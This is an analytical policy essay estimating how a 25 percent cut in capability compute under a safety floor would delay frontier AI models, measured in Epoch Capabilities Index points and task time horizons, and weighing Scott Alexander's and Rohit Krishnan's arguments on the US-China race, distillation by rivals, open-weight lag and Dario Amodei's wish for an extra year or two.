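A company that loses a quarter of its capability compute reaches each level of capability about two months later than it otherwise would. The faster models are improving, the more this delay lowers the capability of its best model on any given date.

### Capability on a given date

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, the basic delay of 2.1 months gives a shortfall of about 2.5 points, and the more likely delay of 1.7 to 2.0 months gives one of 2.0 to 2.3 points.

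Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so 2.5 points is an eighth of the gap between them. The leading models are often closer together than that. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the cut had applied only to OpenAI, its best model would have been just behind Anthropic's.

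If a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can handle, doubles every four months, a delay of *D* months multiplies that length by 2^(−*D*/4). A 2.1-month delay makes the tasks about 31 percent shorter. The table applies both conversions to the basic delays at fivefold growth.

| Cut in capability compute | Delay | ECI points behind | Time horizon of a model that would have reached 16 hours |
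|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.8 months | 0.9 | 14 hours |
| 25 percent | 2.1 months | 2.5 | 11 hours |
| 50 percent | 5.2 months | 6 | 6.5 hours |
| 80 percent | 12 months | 14 | 2 hours |
| 96 percent | 24 months | 28 | 15 minutes |

### How far to trust the two yardsticks

A shortfall of 2.5 points is too small to detect from a single model's score. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals are 3 to 5 points wide for o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and nearly 7 points wide for Gemini 3 Pro.

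Progress is also uneven. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, eight more than the best score in mid-September, less than two months earlier. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154. If the top score rose 20 points in a year, the shortfall would be 3.6 points instead of 2.5. However, Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable.

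If methods that need no extra compute speed up progress, the delay gets shorter and the number of points lost stays the same.

The index also hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. Developers can also inflate scores by tuning models for particular benchmarks, and a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores.

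The four-month doubling of time horizons is plausible but hard to confirm. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 4.3 months. Anthropic gave a similar figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). But METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The best models had already reached that length, so the trend for newer models is largely an extrapolation.

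The 25 percent cut shortens time horizons by 19 percent if they instead double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, and by 39 percent if they double every three months. The two measures also differ on when progress sped up and by how much. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The rule of 5 points per doubling may therefore not hold for long.

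### Alexander's tenfold lead

Whether a delay of this size matters depends partly on how far ahead the leaders are. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander (2025) argues that the safety rules then under discussion in the US (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill) would make almost no difference to that race. The rules mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties.

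Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do similar work, a thousandth of his low estimate of $25 billion for training GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the cost to about 1 percent. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. By his count, America has about ten times as much compute as China, so a 2 percent overhead would reduce its lead to about 9.8 times.

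The delay formula supports Alexander's arithmetic. If compute costs 2 percent more, a fixed budget buys about 2 percent less, which delays progress by less than five days when training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold compute lead equals 17.2 months, within his range of one to two years, and losing 2 percent of compute would reduce it to a 9.8-fold lead, or 17.0 months.

A safety-compute floor can reduce the lead much more. The 25 percent cut would shrink a tenfold lead to 7.5-fold, or from 17 months to 15. That is 14 times the loss Alexander considers, so his conclusion that the loss is negligible doesn't necessarily apply to such a floor. He asks what would happen if there were ten rules that each cost 10 percent, but answers only that other policies matter more. By the formula, those ten rules together would cause a delay of about seven months.

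Alexander considers export control the most important policy. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 10 to 31 times as much compute as China in 2026, depending on smuggling. If the US let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about two. A drop from ten to two is a factor of five, equal to one year of progress if training compute grows fivefold a year. That is nearly six times the delay from the 25 percent cut. But these ratios compare new chips, so the lead in total compute would take longer to shrink that far.

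The tenfold figure is also rough. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. That is a sevenfold lead, or just under 15 months of training compute growth. The location of chips is an imperfect guide to who uses them, since companies can rent computing power abroad.

### Krishnan's objection

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. He argues that no company can cleanly separate the cost of safety rules from the rest of its work, because coordinating with evaluators and lawyers slows everything else. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, he writes, but strains the business by far more than 2.5 percent. He doesn't measure that strain, and he grants that the lawyers may prevent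 enough trouble to justify it.

He is probably right that direct cost is a poor guide to the effect of procedural rules. Suppose a company has to wait three weeks for outside tests before each release. The tests may cost very little, but customers get every model three weeks late, the same delay that a 9 percent cut in compute would cause. The company can keep doing research while it waits, so these delays don't have to add up from one model to the next.

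Friction in the research itself could be worse. If every project took 5 percent longer, a model due in three years could be 1.8 months late, almost as late as it would be after the 25 percent cut. Growing compute would probably make up some of that delay.

The objection has less force for a rule on compute shares, because the loss comes mainly from the compute that the rule moves, which the delay formula already counts. Friction still adds some delay, because staff have to log workloads and get approval for anything they want to keep out of published safety research. But even if friction doubled the loss from a procedural rule from 2 to 4 percent, the same two percentage points would add only about five or six days to the two-month delay from a share rule.

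Krishnan warns that regulations tend to expand, citing finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 2001 attacks. His warning seems more relevant to share rules, because a share rule is a single number that a government can easily raise. The AI Futures Project already proposes raising its safety floor over time. But a government can lower a number just as easily, while a body of procedures and the staff who administer them are harder to cut back.

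He also suspects that the young researchers labs most want to hire would dislike extra compliance work. One reader replied that the strong researchers he knows generally want to build advanced AI with some care, and that many of them have gone to Anthropic. Both rely on personal impressions. If a rule covers every American lab, a researcher could avoid it only by leaving the country or the field.

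Both writers worry more about rules that make AI harder to use. Alexander expects China to accept a lag in models for about ten years and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If he is right, a safety floor that takes compute from customers could harm America's position more than one that slows research, even though taking compute from customers delays no new model. The AI Futures Project's minimum of 70 percent of compute for customers would have the opposite effect, because most labs now give them less than that.

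Krishnan doubts that China is content to follow. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government can redirect money quickly. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a permanent advantage, every month could matter. But Krishnan doesn't put much weight on AI improving itself without human involvement. A commenter on his post added that a company with vastly better AI might be only a few months ahead, and that a rival whose systems improve faster could overtake it.

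### How far behind the rivals are

China is closer to the US in capability than the compute gap suggests. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind, while a seven- to tenfold US compute lead would imply 15 to 17 months. It attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. If the US stopped altogether, the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up. China alone would therefore make 4 to 8 months of normal frontier progress in twelve months, or one third to two thirds of the usual pace.

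Slowing the leader also slows its followers, because they can't distill a model that doesn't exist yet or copy or steal a method nobody has found. A rival that depended entirely on copying would also get each new capability 2.1 months late, so the leader's advantage would stay the same. That advantage would shrink by the full 2.1 months if the rival never copied anything.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is in between. If a year's halt uses up the whole lead, a 2.1-month delay should use up a little under a fifth of it, or 0.7 to 1.4 months. This assumes that copying matters about as much during a small delay as during a complete halt.

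The evidence on how much Chinese labs copy is disputed. Krishnan writes that Chinese innovation doesn't currently seem to depend on espionage or stolen models. Chinese labs could still be doing a lot of distillation, such as MiniMax's reported use of Claude. If Chinese labs are more independent than the AI Futures Project thinks, the lead would shrink by closer to two months.

Security could matter more than either estimate. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out a major state's spies, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company builds one. Going slower while improving security quickly could leave the US with a larger lead at that point. Alexander credits SB 53 with making companies report how they protect unreleased models. Krishnan replies that labs already spend a lot to protect models worth billions, though he agrees the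 protection could be stronger.

Epoch AI tracks a different group of followers, the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed models. The frontier must have risen faster than its long-run trend of 14 points a year during this period, since 8 points would take about seven months at that rate. The basic delay from the 25 percent cut is about half of the four-month lag and a third of the 8-point lag. The true lag may be longer, since some evidence suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for benchmarks.

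Many open-weight developers, including Z.ai, are in China, and an American safety floor wouldn't bind them. The government could still lift the rule if one of them came close to the frontier.

### Companies under the same rule

Suppose one lab has 150 units of capability compute and another has 100. If both lose a quarter, they have 112.5 and 75. The first still has 1.5 times as much, so its lead is still three months if compute grows fivefold a year. A rule that cuts every company's capability compute by the same percentage delays them all equally and leaves their order unchanged.

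A company that made the same cut alone would take a larger risk. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months. A two-month delay would use up most of even the longest lead since then.

However, the same safety floor can require different cuts at different companies. If companies take all the compute for a 25 percent floor from research, OpenAI's delay is 1.6 months longer than Anthropic's. That difference corresponds to 1.9 ECI points, nearly the whole gap between the two companies' best models in mid-September.

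Differences like these come from how the companies already work, so a government could not easily use the rule to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage over limits based on risk assessments, where an assessor's bias is harder to prove.

### An extra year or two

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wished for "an extra year or two" in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On its recent trend, the ECI rises 14 to 28 points in that time. Under the basic formula, a one-year delay would require an 80 percent cut in capability compute, and a two-year delay would require a 96 percent cut.

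The required cuts are a little deeper if some progress in methods doesn't depend on compute. If methods improve threefold a year and compute drives 50 to 80 percent of that improvement, a one-year delay requires a cut of 83 to 87 percent, and a two-year delay requires 97 to 98 percent. A company that now gives half its compute to capability research would have 7 to 9 percent of its compute left for that research under a one-year delay, and 1 to 1.5 percent under a two-year delay. If compute growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the cuts under the basic formula would be much smaller, at 60 percent for one year and 84 percent for two.

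At today's growth rate, a safety floor might not be able to delay progress by two years. Even if the same company did no capability research, the spillover from safety research to capabilities that the AI Futures Project assumes at a 25 percent safety share would limit the basic delay to about 17 months. A two-year delay would require either a smaller safety share, with the rest of the compute serving customers, or safety research that helps capabilities less.

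Competition with China also limits how long the US can delay. On the AI Futures Project's figures, a one-year delay in the US alone would use up roughly the whole US lead, and a two-year delay would probably put China ahead unless it slowed down too. The group thinks domestic rules can delay progress by "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could delay it by years and possibly decades. But under such an agreement, countries could build up large amounts of compute that they weren't using for capability research. If the agreement then collapsed, they could switch all of it to that research at once, and the takeoff could be very fast.
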